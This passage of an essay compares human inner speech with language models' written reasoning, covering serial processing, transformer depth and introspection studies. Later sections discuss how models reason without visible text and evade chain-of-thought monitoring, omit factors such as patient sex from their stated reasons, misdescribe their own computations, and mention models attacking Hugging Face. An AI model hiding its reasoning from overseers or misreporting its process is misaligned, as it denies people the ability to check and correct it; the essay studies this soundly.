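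A year later, Zylberberg, Dehaene and colleagues (2011), in *The human Turing machine*, extended the idea to chains of steps. In their theory, extensive parallel processing feeds a slow, serial system of rules. Support for each rule builds up from what the person perceives and remembers, and the first rule with enough support takes effect. It changes the contents of memory, which changes the support for the next rule. The researchers have also simulated a system of this kind that rearranges coloured blocks to match a target over several moves.

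For example, a person sees the digit 4 and has to add two, then say whether the result is larger than five. Her visual system recognises the 4 by processing many features at once. The rule for adding two gathers the most support, takes effect, and leaves 6 in memory. The rule for comparing then uses the 6 to produce the answer "larger". The second step needs the result of the first, but the theory works equally well whether she holds the 6 as a word, a picture of the numeral or a sense of quantity.

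Sackur and Dehaene (2009), in *The cognitive architecture for chaining of two mental operations*, gave people this kind of problem and found that steps that should run one after another partly overlap. The comparison starts before the addition has finished, and at first it uses the digit on the screen. With a 4, this early comparison points to "smaller", the wrong answer, and the person has to overcome it. With a 6, there is no conflict, because both the original digit and the result are larger than five.

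They also flashed digits too briefly for people to see consciously. The brain could still carry out either operation alone, but could not chain them. This suggests that conscious reasoning is serial for a reason unrelated to talking. Consciousness may be needed to pass a result from one operation to the next.

Fan, Singh and colleagues (2011) found in *The cost of serially chaining two cognitive operations* that people take longer to do two tasks when the second uses the result of the first than when the two are unrelated. This extra time is in addition to the usual delay. Even sums that feel immediate may have stages. Pinheiro-Chagas, Dotan and colleagues (2017), in *Finger Tracking Reveals the Covert Stages of Mental Arithmetic*, asked adults to point to the answers to single-digit sums on a number line. Their fingers first moved towards the larger of the two numbers, then gradually turned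 towards the answer.

These experiments don't test the identity claim, because participants were free to say "six" to themselves, and half a second is long enough for one word. They do bear on the origin claim, in which Dennett uses the habit of self-talk to explain how a parallel brain comes to produce a serial stream. If a shared router can produce seriality by itself, self-talk may explain only what people do with the serial stream, such as asking themselves questions and keeping at a problem. Dennett could accept much of this, since he also thinks the stream arises when one coalition of specialists gives way to another. He could add that everyone in these experiments had been talking to themselves since childhood.

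### Language first, silence later

The same reply applies to the aphasic patients. S.A. spoke fluently for decades before his illness, and S.O. had learned enough mathematics to teach at a university. They may have needed language to develop their ability to reason, but not to use it later. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, made this point in its coverage of the arithmetic study, noting that the men had not had brain damage from birth. Varley and colleagues accept that number words, and perhaps grammar, may help children learn mathematics. Kean and colleagues also leave open whether people need exposure to language to learn to reason logically.

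The reply works only for the origin claim, not for the other two. If S.A. can now find rules and solve equations without sentences, his conscious reasoning neither consists of inner speech nor needs grammar, however he acquired it. The reply is also not evidence for the origin claim, which researchers have to test by studying people who have little language while they are learning to reason.

Varley and colleagues point to children with developmental language disorders. In some of them, ability in mathematics does not match ability in language, which suggests that one can develop without much help from the other. But these children still hear and use language, so studying them cannot show what would happen without any language.

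Deaf people who learn a language late are a better test. Many deaf children have hearing parents who do not sign, and may have little access to any language early on. The evidence about their reasoning is mixed and hard to interpret. Baldo and colleagues report impaired reasoning in people with language delay as well as in people with aphasia. This fits the origin claim, but a child who misses early language also misses conversation, explanations and much of what other children learn at school. Siegal (2001), in *Mind over grammar*, reviewed studies of deaf children and concluded that knowing grammar is not enough for reasoning about other people's beliefs, which may also depend on talking with others about what they think. Language could still be necessary for such reasoning.

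Infants are the only large group of people who have not yet learned a language. According to Gilmore, McCarthy and Spelke (2007), in *Symbolic arithmetic knowledge without instruction*, even infants can add or subtract two groups of dots and compare the result with a third group, as long as an approximate answer will do. This task has the same basic structure as Sackur and Dehaene's problem, an arithmetical step followed by a comparison. If infants pass a result from one step to the next, some serial processing comes before language and self-talk. However, they might instead form a single rough expectation of how many dots there should be, and researchers cannot ask them whether they are conscious of any steps.

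Logical inference seems to come later, or at least to be harder to detect. In a simple case, a child learns that a toy is in one of two boxes, sees that the first is empty and concludes that the toy is in the second. Kean and colleagues cite one study that found this kind of reasoning in infants who could not yet talk, and another in which children as old as two and a half failed. The failures could mean that children need some language before they can reason this way, or that young children have trouble remembering the options and controlling their attention, as the tasks require.

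The case that language helps at the start is stronger for exact arithmetic. Varley and colleagues mention research on Amazonian peoples whose numerical abilities seem limited because their languages lack words for larger numbers. These adults have a full language and presumably talk to themselves, so the finding concerns number words and does not show that self-talk creates serial reasoning.

*Symbols and mental programs*, by Dehaene, Al Roumi and colleagues, proposes instead that humans are set apart by having several internal languages, for mathematics, music, shapes and so on, each with a small set of symbols that combine into programs. These languages use brain circuits outside the classical language areas. If this hypothesis is right, children could develop a capacity for long chains of reasoning with little help from learning to talk.

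Animals could help to decide between these accounts, since they never learn to talk. Zylberberg and colleagues meant their router to model primate brains in general, and they cite recordings from monkeys doing a task with several ordered steps. The monkeys' neurons produced signals resembling those that end each step in the model. This is some evidence that a brain without language can carry out steps in order. But a monkey may learn a fixed sequence through long training, whereas the shopper can work out her change the first time she sees the prices.

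## Comparing a language model's written reasoning with human inner speech

A shopper doing a sum in their head can carry £12.30 from one step to the next as a silent word, a pictured figure or a sense of the amount without words or images. Most language models, however, have to write down a result that has been through all their internal processing before they can start another round of processing on it.

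### How text extends the computation

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. To choose the next token, it runs the text so far through a stack of layers, each performing a fixed set of operations on the output of the layer below. The top layer gives every token in the vocabulary a probability. The software then picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the stack again.

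A transformer, the design behind most current language models, has the same number of layers for an easy problem as for a hard one. While the model works on a new token, it can use what it computed for earlier tokens, but each layer can use only results from the layers below it. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) work out the consequence in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*: information can get from a late layer back to an early one only as written text.

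In a language model with 80 layers, a chain of operations that each depend on the previous one can pass through at most 80 layers before the model produces a token. Each token then becomes input for the next, so over 500 tokens a single chain can pass through up to 500 × 80 = 40,000 layers. The model approaches that limit only if the tokens carry results forward. Writing "the" 500 times would add almost no useful sequential computation. Each token also carries little information, at most about 17 bits (log₂ 100,000) for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

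Layers are a rough measure of depth, because some kinds do more work in sequence than others. Brown-Cohen and colleagues break the network into simple operations on at most two numbers and count the longest chain. Adding four numbers takes two rounds, the first to add two pairs and the second to add their totals, and adding *n* numbers takes about log₂ *n* rounds. By this count, the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family has a depth of at most 11,662 operations per token.

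Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a similar estimate for any standard transformer:

depth ≈ *L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17),

where *L* is the number of layers, *d* is how many numbers represent each token inside the model, *S* is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. If the 80-layer model has *d* = 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens, its depth is 80 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 6,880. So even a single token can come at the end of nearly 7,000 small operations in a row, none of them visible in the text.

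Designers can lengthen this hidden chain. A looped transformer runs some layers more than once, so 60 layers used twice are as deep as 120 used once. Other designs feed the model's internal state back in without turning it into a token, and ten such steps multiply the depth by ten. In September 2026, Kahn reported in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* that OpenAI had looped part of its Astra model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of the depth of GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model. Doubling the depth of the 80-layer model would raise its maximum to 160 layer steps for one token and 80,000 for 500 tokens.

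### Human thought in writing about AI

Journalists and researchers routinely describe language models' reasoning in terms of human thought. Chivers (2026), for example, is headlined *OpenAI's new Astra model has private thoughts* and describes earlier models as writing ideas down in a scratchpad. In this description, the text is a set of notes, and the thoughts are whatever the model does not write. People who call the text an "inner monologue" instead treat the text itself as the thought.

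Some technical papers start from strong claims about people. In *Time-Scaling Is What Agents Need Now*, Liu and Wang (2026) write that inner speech has "irreplaceable importance in human rational thinking and problem solving". They cite research in which people with more inner speech regulated their thinking better and people whose inner speech was blocked did worse. Those findings would show that inner speech helps, but "irreplaceable" is hard to reconcile with the case of S.A., who found rules in lists of numbers after losing most of his language. Liu and Wang also argue that AI systems should spread their reasoning over more steps. That argument doesn't need the psychology, because a model's fixed number of layers is reason enough.

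*MIRROR* (2025) describes a system with an "Inner Monologue Manager" and states as background that humans "maintain continuous self-directed narrative". Lena believed this about herself until she wore a beeper, and sampling has not found continuous narration in most participants. *MIRROR* also predicts that a system will be more coherent if it keeps to the first person throughout. Engineers can test this prediction on the system, and the result will not depend on how many people have a continuous inner narrative.

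Some AI research draws on Vygotsky's account of how children's talk turns inward. Musat, Tolins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that robust reasoning in AI comes from linguistic self-reflection, which a system should acquire by internalising good conversations. They say they would have to give up this idea if a system trained on solitary written reasoning handled unfamiliar problems as well as one trained on records of agents settling disputes. *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026) draws on a later part of Vygotsky's account. It trains a component to compress long descriptions of behaviour, as children's self-talk supposedly shortens when it becomes silent. The "inner thoughts" in *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts* (2025) instead run alongside a conversation and help the system decide when to speak up, and the paper expressly distinguishes them from chain of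 thought.

In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner proposes that a language model could serve as the inner speech of a larger system rather than as a whole mind. The model would be slow and serial because it produces one token at a time, while other parts for vision, memory or movement would work in parallel and take its sentences as input. Google built a robot with a similar design, called Inner Monologue. One component describes the scene in words, a language model proposes an action, and another component reports whether the action worked. When researchers made a block too heavy to lift and hinted at the reason for the failure, the language model proposed finding a lighter one.

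The robot's words connect parts that might otherwise be unable to share information, much as talking to oneself does in Dennett's story of the virtual wire. A single language model's chain of thought is a less obvious case, because the layers that write the text and those that read it belong to the same network.

Buckner also sees that human variation is a problem for the idea that people reason mainly in inner speech. If inner speech were essential, a substantial part of the population could not reason, which Buckner calls "unlikely and uncharitable". Buckner cites Nedergaard and Lupyan's study, but its low scorers mostly reported some inner speech, so it supports the point less well than the studies of aphasia do. Buckner's conclusion that people can reach the same result through words, images or other means still fits the wider evidence.

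In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) compare the hidden reasoning text of recent models with what people report when they reflect on their own thoughts and feelings. They call this text an "inner monologue" and cite Hurlburt, Heavey and Kelsey's 2013 paper on inner speaking. That paper is an awkward source for the comparison because many of its examples, such as Angela's "Thai food!", have little to do with reasoning. However, Comșa and Shanahan claim only a resemblance and deliberately don't address consciousness.

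*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) criticizes the use of "thinking", "reasoning" and "chain of thought" to describe language models. It coins "glosslighting" for using a familiar term in a narrow technical sense while still benefiting from its everyday meaning. The paper that popularized chain of thought left open whether the network was "actually 'reasoning'", yet its title says that the method "elicits reasoning". When challenged, researchers can therefore retreat to the more modest claim.

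LaCroix and colleagues are right about that slide, but they understate the role of the text when they describe chain of thought as simply having the model generate more of it before the answer. The added text gives the model a longer serial computation, which changes what it can do. "Thinking" also has no single clear meaning in humans for engineers to distort, since Alice, Betty and Carol used the word for three different experiences.

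### Silent speech, notes and written reasoning

A person working on paper resembles a language model in some ways that a person talking silently does not, so the comparison needs both.

| | Silent speech | Notes on paper | A model's written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the words exist as a record? | No | Yes | Yes, though users may not see it |
| Do they cause later steps? | Sometimes, and it is hard to tell when | They can if the writer rereads or remembers them | They enter the computation of every later token, with varying effect |
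| Does anyone experience them? | Yes, by definition | Normally, while writing or reading | Unknown |
| Could the task go ahead without them? | Often, depending on the person and the task | Often, until there is too much to remember | Yes for short chains, but not for very long ones in a standard transformer |
| How do other people learn of them? | From reports and, to a small extent, brain recordings | By reading | By reading |

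Written reasoning differs most plainly from inner speech in that it leaves a record. Nobody can replay the sentence that the woman Vicente and Jorba describe silently said about flying to Hawaii to check whether it began with "I", but a developer who saved a model's text can check whether it includes a particular word. The dispute over questionnaires and beepers therefore doesn't arise for the model's text. The text still needs interpretation, because it leaves out the thousands of operations behind each token.

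Causes are harder to establish in both cases, for different reasons. With a person, such as Frankish's party-goer, researchers don't know whether a silent sentence led to the decision or only expressed it. A model is designed to use each token in computing the next, as long as that token remains within the text the model can take in, but the words may not affect its answer through the meaning a reader finds in them. Buckner cites work in which models trained to write rows of dots solved problems they otherwise could not. The dots don't record intermediate results, but each extra token lets the model do more computation in parallel.

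Inner speech, in the sense that Hurlburt studies, is by definition an experience, but a language model's text exists whether or not anything experiences it. Calling that text "inner speech" in Hurlburt's sense therefore implies that the model is conscious. If a writer means only that the text guides the model's later steps, it is clearer to say that.

Evidence from aphasia and brain imaging counts strongly against the dependence claim, that reasoning needs words, in people, but it may be a poor guide to language models. The brain can apparently keep passing results from one operation to the next without putting them into words, whereas a standard transformer can do so only until it reaches its last layer. Something like the dependence claim could therefore be true of a transformer but false of people.

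Even there, the text need not be good English. The network needs tokens that it can write and then read back, and a private code would lengthen the chain as well as a sentence would. The aphasic men's arithmetic likewise relied more on written symbols than on speech. Models write readable sentences because developers first train them to predict human text, which gives the tokens roughly the meanings people give them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that this argument weakens as developers do more training that rewards correct answers, since such training favors whatever use of tokens helps.

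A model's written reasoning can be read directly, whereas people learn about someone else's inner speech by asking and are unsure whether the words were there. Readers of the model's text are still unsure what processing went with it, and asking the model doesn't help much by itself. When Comșa and Shanahan had Google's Gemini write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process, it reported reading the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. They conclude that it was imitating the way human writers talk about their work.

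In a second, more successful test, Comșa and Shanahan varied Gemini's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. They asked it to write a sentence and then judge whether the temperature was high or low. At a low temperature it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth" and correctly answered "low". At a high temperature it wrote a strange line about hordes stampeding for love and answered "high". Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal case of introspection, because the temperature shaped the sentence and the sentence led to the report. They present selected examples and do not measure accuracy, and they note that other attempts failed. This way of judging the setting is close to the self-interpretation that Carruthers describes in people. But another reader could have drawn the same conclusion from the same sentence, so the model had no special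 access to itself.

### "Humans think in words, so the text is the thinking"

The premise that conscious reasoning is verbal is too strong, since some people report wordless thoughts at many of the beeps that prompt them to describe their experience. Even Frankish attributes the remembering and predicting between sentences of inner speech to automatic processes. If language models resemble people in this respect, a good deal of processing probably happens between their written sentences.

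Even if every human reasoned only in silent English, a language model's text might do something else, because the model is a different system with a different history. The opposite argument, that a model's text plays no part in its reasoning because some people reason without words, fails for the same reason. Human variation can remove a reason for believing something about models if that reason was a supposed fact about people, but it can't establish how any model works.

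Some people can use words to work through steps of their reasoning in some tasks, as T12's arrows and the verbal interference studies suggest. Someone who silently says "six" in order to carry it is using the word, even if her neighbour would picture the digit. A model that writes "£12.30" and then subtracts it from £20 may be using its words in the same way. We can test this by changing the amount it wrote and seeing whether the result of the subtraction changes accordingly.

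### "No text, so no reasoning"

A lack of words, or of reported words, is very weak evidence that a person isn't reasoning. Anyone who relied on it would wrongly dismiss S.A.'s work on number lists and Abigail's wordless wondering about Julio's truck.

The rule also fails for models, for reasons unrelated to people. An 80-layer model can carry out many steps in sequence before it produces a single token, and the shopper's sum has only two. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes internal patterns that let its model Claude work with a concept without writing it down. Sheffield and colleagues also mention methods that train a model, without adding layers, to do in one pass what it used to write out over several. One model may therefore need to write a paragraph of working for a problem that another of the same depth can solve without writing any.

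This matters to people who supervise models by reading their written reasoning. According to Kahn, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, said that reading chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could reconstruct how OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. The text is valuable in a case like that because it contains a plan, but if the models had written nothing, investigators could not have concluded that there was no plan.

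A weaker version of the rule does hold for standard transformers. If a problem requires a longer chain of steps than the model's layers allow, the model cannot solve it while computing a single token, so it has to write something or use an outside tool. Theorists have good reason to think such problems exist. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that, under widely believed conjectures, some problems that a computer can solve in a reasonable time, including certain kinds of planning, cannot be solved by any circuit whose depth grows very slowly with the size of the problem.

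The theory concerns what happens as problems grow, so a supervisor cannot use it to determine which of today's tasks are too long to do silently. The limit also rises with every loop that designers add, which is why Sheffield and colleagues want AI companies to publish the depth of their models. They found no open model that writes out its reasoning in ordinary text with a depth above 17,000, but a design that passed its internal state along for thousands of tokens would far exceed that. Nobody has a comparable figure for people, and knowing that someone had no inner speech for ten seconds does not show how many steps she could have taken.

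### "It reads like a monologue, so there is a conscious stream"

The style of a model's reasoning text is almost no evidence either way about whether the model experiences anything, though the text often includes phrases such as "wait, let me check that", which can be hard to read without imagining someone having the thought. Developers train these models on an enormous amount of human writing, including diaries, worked solutions and descriptions of what thinking feels like. A model trained that way would write in the first person, hesitate and correct itself whether or not it experienced anything.

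A voice that sounds like one person's is weak evidence that one person's experience lies behind it. The report of reading the poem aloud, for example, sounds like a memory but describes something that never happened. Buckner makes a related point about models trained only to predict text, which he calls "agent smoothies" because they draw on tens of millions of documents by people with different views. Such a model may answer an insult angrily, but if the user deletes the insult, no trace of the anger remains. Buckner acknowledges that this description may not fit newer models as well.

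Lena and Ryan Langdon sincerely described inner monologues that sampling barely detected, so readers should also be cautious about inferring the experience of a monologue from a description of one. Both were conscious all along, as were the students who had no inner speaking in any sample. Consciousness therefore does not need a verbal stream, and a lack of readable reasoning text could not rule out consciousness in a model.

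Someone who accepts Dennett's account of the Joycean machine might object that much of human consciousness is a serial stream of words on parallel hardware, and that a model has such a stream too. This argument is serious, but it depends on how the system is organised, not on how its text sounds. It implies that a model that reasoned in an unreadable private code would have as good a claim to consciousness as one that wrote "hmm", and that a printed novel by Joyce would have no claim, even though it reads more like a stream of consciousness than any model's written reasoning.

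## Checking the comparison against how models reason

Researchers have to rely largely on what a person tells them to judge whether she reasoned without words, or whether she described her reasoning correctly. They can check a language model more directly, because software can count the tokens it writes and they can record and alter its internal activity while it works.

### Answers without working

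One way to test for reasoning without text is to ask a question that takes several steps and let the model write only the answer. Rohan Subramani's *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (2026) does this with 24 prompts and two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6 Astra. One question asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. Belgrade's airport is named after the inventor, so the model has to recall his name, count the letters and find the element. Subramani then added a step by describing Belgrade instead of naming it.

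| How the question identifies Belgrade | Astra correct | Sol correct | Attempts per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| As the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| As the farthest-downstream capital on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| As the farthest-downstream capital on the longest river through Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% | 20 |

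OpenAI's software reported no reasoning tokens on any attempt. Astra is also unlikely to have memorised the answers, because Subramani made up many of the questions. It might still have skipped some steps, though Subramani doubts this for most of the questions. The last two rows of the table support that view. Having to supply Einstein's birthplace, a well-known fact, cut Astra's score from 62% to 20%, whereas a model with a shortcut to the answer should lose little from one more familiar step.

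This was an informal study with few attempts per question. Both models failed every attempt to decode a short message from a worked example. Subramani thinks people who know the relevant facts could answer the questions Astra missed, apart from the puzzles, in under two minutes.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* tries to measure this ability as a time horizon ("CoT" is short for chain of thought). A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which a model succeeds half the time. The estimate for Astra without written reasoning is between 8 minutes and an hour, against about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the test sets, which left too few hard tasks to show where it starts to fail. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. The range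 depends on this bold assumption, which lowered their best estimate from 2.5 hours to 19 minutes.

Scores on individual tests are easier to interpret. On competition mathematics without written working, GPT-5.5 got 39% right and Astra 77%. On Sudoku, scores rose only from 25% to 31%. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents similar evidence. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that Astra could solve contest problems without written working even when they would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had reached problems that would take about 6 minutes.

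These minutes measure how hard a problem is for people, who would normally write several pages while solving it. They don't show how Astra compares with a person working silently and without paper. Nobody seems to have measured how far people with little inner speech can get under those conditions.

### Why models need less text

Pretraining is the first stage of a model's training, in which it learns to predict text. Researchers measure how well it does so by its perplexity:

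perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the *i*-th of *N* tokens before seeing it. If a model gave every correct token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity would be 4, as though it were guessing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining tend to reason better without text. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence that the two are strongly correlated. One plausible reason is that people often write down a result without the working. For example, a model that predicts the answers at the back of a textbook has to get from problem to answer without any text in between.

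This complicates the comparison with Frankish's example of long division, because a language model with better pretraining may do in one step what an earlier model had to write out. Still, Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* attributes most of the capability gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning, so models have become better at using text even as they need less of it for a given problem.

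According to Subramani, OpenAI attributes Astra's improvement to a more intelligent model rather than to looping, but Subramani suspects that looping helps a great deal. Suppose a network computes only in its upper layers that Einstein came from Ulm, but the facts about Ulm are stored in lower layers. An ordinary transformer would have to write a token before it could look up the river that runs through Ulm, whereas a looped one can pass through the lower layers again.

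A written token therefore works a little like the virtual wire in Dennett's story, and a loop can make the same connection without words. If Subramani is right, some of the text that earlier models wrote made up for a missing connection. But Astra and Sol may differ in many ways besides looping. A fair test would compare two models with the same training, only one of which had the loop.

### Thinking about aquariums

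A model that answers without writing out its reasoning may still have internal activity that researchers can interpret. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, looked for it by telling Anthropic's Claude models to write a particular sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums".

A model's activity at each layer is a long list of numbers, known as a vector. Researchers can find a vector for a concept by comparing the model's activity on two texts. For capital letters, for example, Lindsey subtracted Claude's activity on a control prompt from its activity on a prompt written in capitals. In the aquarium experiment, Lindsey measured how closely the activity at each token of the sentence matched the vector for "aquariums". A close match would mean that the network was representing aquariums while writing about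 something else.

In some layers, the match was above the baseline both when the model was told to think about the word and when it was told not to, but it was stronger when the model was told to. Both instructions mention aquariums, so simply reading the word might leave a trace in the network. That could explain why the match never fell to the baseline, but it could not easily explain why one instruction produced a stronger match than the other. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had a similar effect to a direct instruction.

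All the models in the study showed this basic effect, whatever their general ability. The newer ones showed some signs of a clearer separation between thinking about a word and saying it. The layers in which a word is represented can help to tell the two apart. The last layers set the probabilities of the next token, so a strong representation of "aquariums" there would come close to an impulse to write the word. A representation confined to earlier layers might influence the model without pushing it to write the word.

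The nearest human case is T12, whose speech area carried more information when T12 remembered arrows in words than as a picture. Lindsey's vector doesn't show whether Claude kept the concept active in words, because it may represent the idea of an aquarium rather than the English word. The result also doesn't establish unsymbolized thinking, because that term refers to an experience, and Lindsey deliberately leaves open whether Claude has any. Keeping a concept active is not reasoning, though a model that couldn't do it would struggle to carry a result from one step to the next without writing it out.

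### Serial reasoning with blended words

Some engineers have tried to get models to reason without words, partly because of evidence about people. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) cites brain research, including work by Fedorenko and Varley, as an inspiration for "soft thinking". The idea is that if human reasoning can happen without language, models might reason better with something richer than one word at a time.

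Normally, the software picks one token at each step and discards the other candidates. In soft thinking, the model receives a blend of them instead. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it at the network's input, and the blend is their average weighted by probability:

blend = Σ *p*ᵢ**e**ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of token *i* and **e**ᵢ is its embedding. If the model gives "add" a probability of 0.6 and "subtract" 0.4, the next step starts from 60% of one and 40% of the other. Many researchers hoped that this would let a model follow several lines of reasoning at once, and only settle on words for the final answer.

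Wu and colleagues tested this on almost a million steps that one model, QwQ-32B, took while working on problems from a mathematics competition. They compared what the model predicted next after the full blend, after the most likely token alone, and after the second most likely token alone. They measured the differences with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical and highest when they have nothing in common. The predictions after the blend were nearly identical to those after the most likely token, and often almost completely different from those after the second.

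In many of these steps, though, the top token may have made up most of the blend. Wu and colleagues therefore picked points where the two leading tokens led to different lines of reasoning, and set their shares to 0.6 and 0.4 by hand. They then decoded the activity at each layer into its most likely tokens and checked which line those tokens belonged to. Both lines gained strength in the first two or three layers. After that, the line with the 0.6 share dominated and the other faded, although its share had been only slightly smaller.

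Soft thinking also did slightly worse than ordinary written reasoning. Averaged over eight tests, QwQ-32B scored 80.1% with blends and 82.4% when it picked tokens at random according to their probabilities. The gap was larger for the two other models. Wu and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop in which the model keeps following its most probable option. When they added controlled randomness to the blends, the models did better than with ordinary written reasoning, so the extra information in a blend can be useful.

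This result separates serial reasoning from verbal reasoning. A blend of "add" and "subtract" is not a word anyone could write or say, yet the model, without single words to reason in, still mostly followed one line of reasoning instead of several in parallel. Both options are briefly active in the early layers, which looks a little like the competition between rules in Zylberberg and colleagues' theory of the brain.

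But these models had learned to reason with one token at a time, and they may treat a blend as a noisy version of a familiar word. Models trained on blends might keep several options open for longer. The blends are also still partly linguistic, since they are made from word embeddings. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how models trained on text behave than of what a model without words would do.

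### Carrying the one

Models sometimes describe their reasoning incorrectly even for very short problems. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The network used two paths in parallel. One estimated the size of the sum, while the other computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the one, then add the tens.

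That method is correct, but the model didn't use it. The mistake is understandable because the model learned to explain addition from people who carry the one, but developed its own way of adding without anyone describing it. Lindsey also notes that models can describe their own calculations inaccurately.

The model was wrong about the process behind an answer, and people are unreliable about such processes too. The people who chose an item because of its position, and then praised its quality, are a closer match for the model than Ryan Langdon, who believed his monologue never stopped. Langdon also gave a familiar description of thinking that did not fit what researchers found, but his mistake was about how often he had a certain experience.

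Lena corrected her view of her own monologue with the help of a beeper. A model would need some access to its own processing to correct its account of addition in a comparable way. Comșa and Shanahan found little sign of such access when they directly asked Gemini to estimate its temperature setting, since it mostly answered that it had none. Its correct answers could have come from reading its own text.

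Lindsey's experiments were meant to exclude that route. In one, the researchers added the vector for a concept directly to Claude's internal activity and asked whether it noticed an unexpected thought. After they injected the vector for capital letters, Claude reported something to do with loudness or shouting, and did so before the concept could have appeared in its text. The two best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, did this about 20% of the time when the injection was in the right layer and at the right strength. Lindsey warns that other details in these reports, such as a remark that the thought felt "overly intense", may be made up.

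In another experiment, the researchers put the word "bread" into Claude's answer where it did not belong, and Claude called it an accident. When they also injected the concept of bread into Claude's internal activity from before the word appeared, Claude accepted the word as intentional. This suggests that Claude used its earlier internal state, as well as the text, to judge what it had meant to say. It also shows that such a judgment can be wrong, because the researchers had planted the apparent intention.

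These reports are therefore sometimes more than an imitation of human ones. However, the injections are unnatural, most attempts fail, and detecting a planted concept is very different from knowing how one adds. The checks also differ from those on people. Researchers can compare a model's description of how it did a sum with the computation itself, but they do not know whether the model has any experience to describe. Langdon's experience was not in doubt, but nobody else could observe it.

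### What the text alone can tell a reader

Written reasoning is still useful evidence. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading it can detect misbehaviour far more effectively than watching only a model's actions and answers. If a model writes that it plans to delete a file, a reader has good reason to check for the deletion. A reader looking for the cause of a wrong answer can start with a wrong figure in the working. But the text may also help a model for reasons unrelated to its meaning.

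In the study of Astra's time horizon, researchers added a row of numbers ("1, 2, 3...") after each question while still allowing no reasoning text. The numbers were unrelated to the problem, but adding 500 of them raised Astra's score on competition mathematics by about 12 percentage points, and adding 10 raised it by about 2. The extra tokens gave the network more room to compute, as the rows of dots did in the work that Buckner describes. On another test, adding 10 numbers lowered the score by 14 points. A paragraph of sensible reasoning could also help a model partly by giving it more room to compute, and readers couldn't tell from the text how much of the benefit came from that.

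A model's written reasoning can also leave out things that influence its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) tested four open models from the Qwen and Gemma families, including on difficult medical diagnoses that they could not do well without written reasoning. The patient's sex strongly affected which diagnoses the models gave, but they almost never mentioned it as a reason. This is evidence against the idea that a model has to reveal its reasons whenever it needs to write in order to reason. It may need the text for most of the diagnosis and still be influenced by something it doesn't write down.

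The same applies to a description of a method. A reader can use "carry the one" to check the sum, but the phrase does not show that the model carried the one. Claude used two processes to add 36 and 59, so a single written line of argument does not mean that only one process produced it. To find out whether a patient's sex affected a diagnosis, a reader would have to change the sex in the question, run the model many times and compare the answers.
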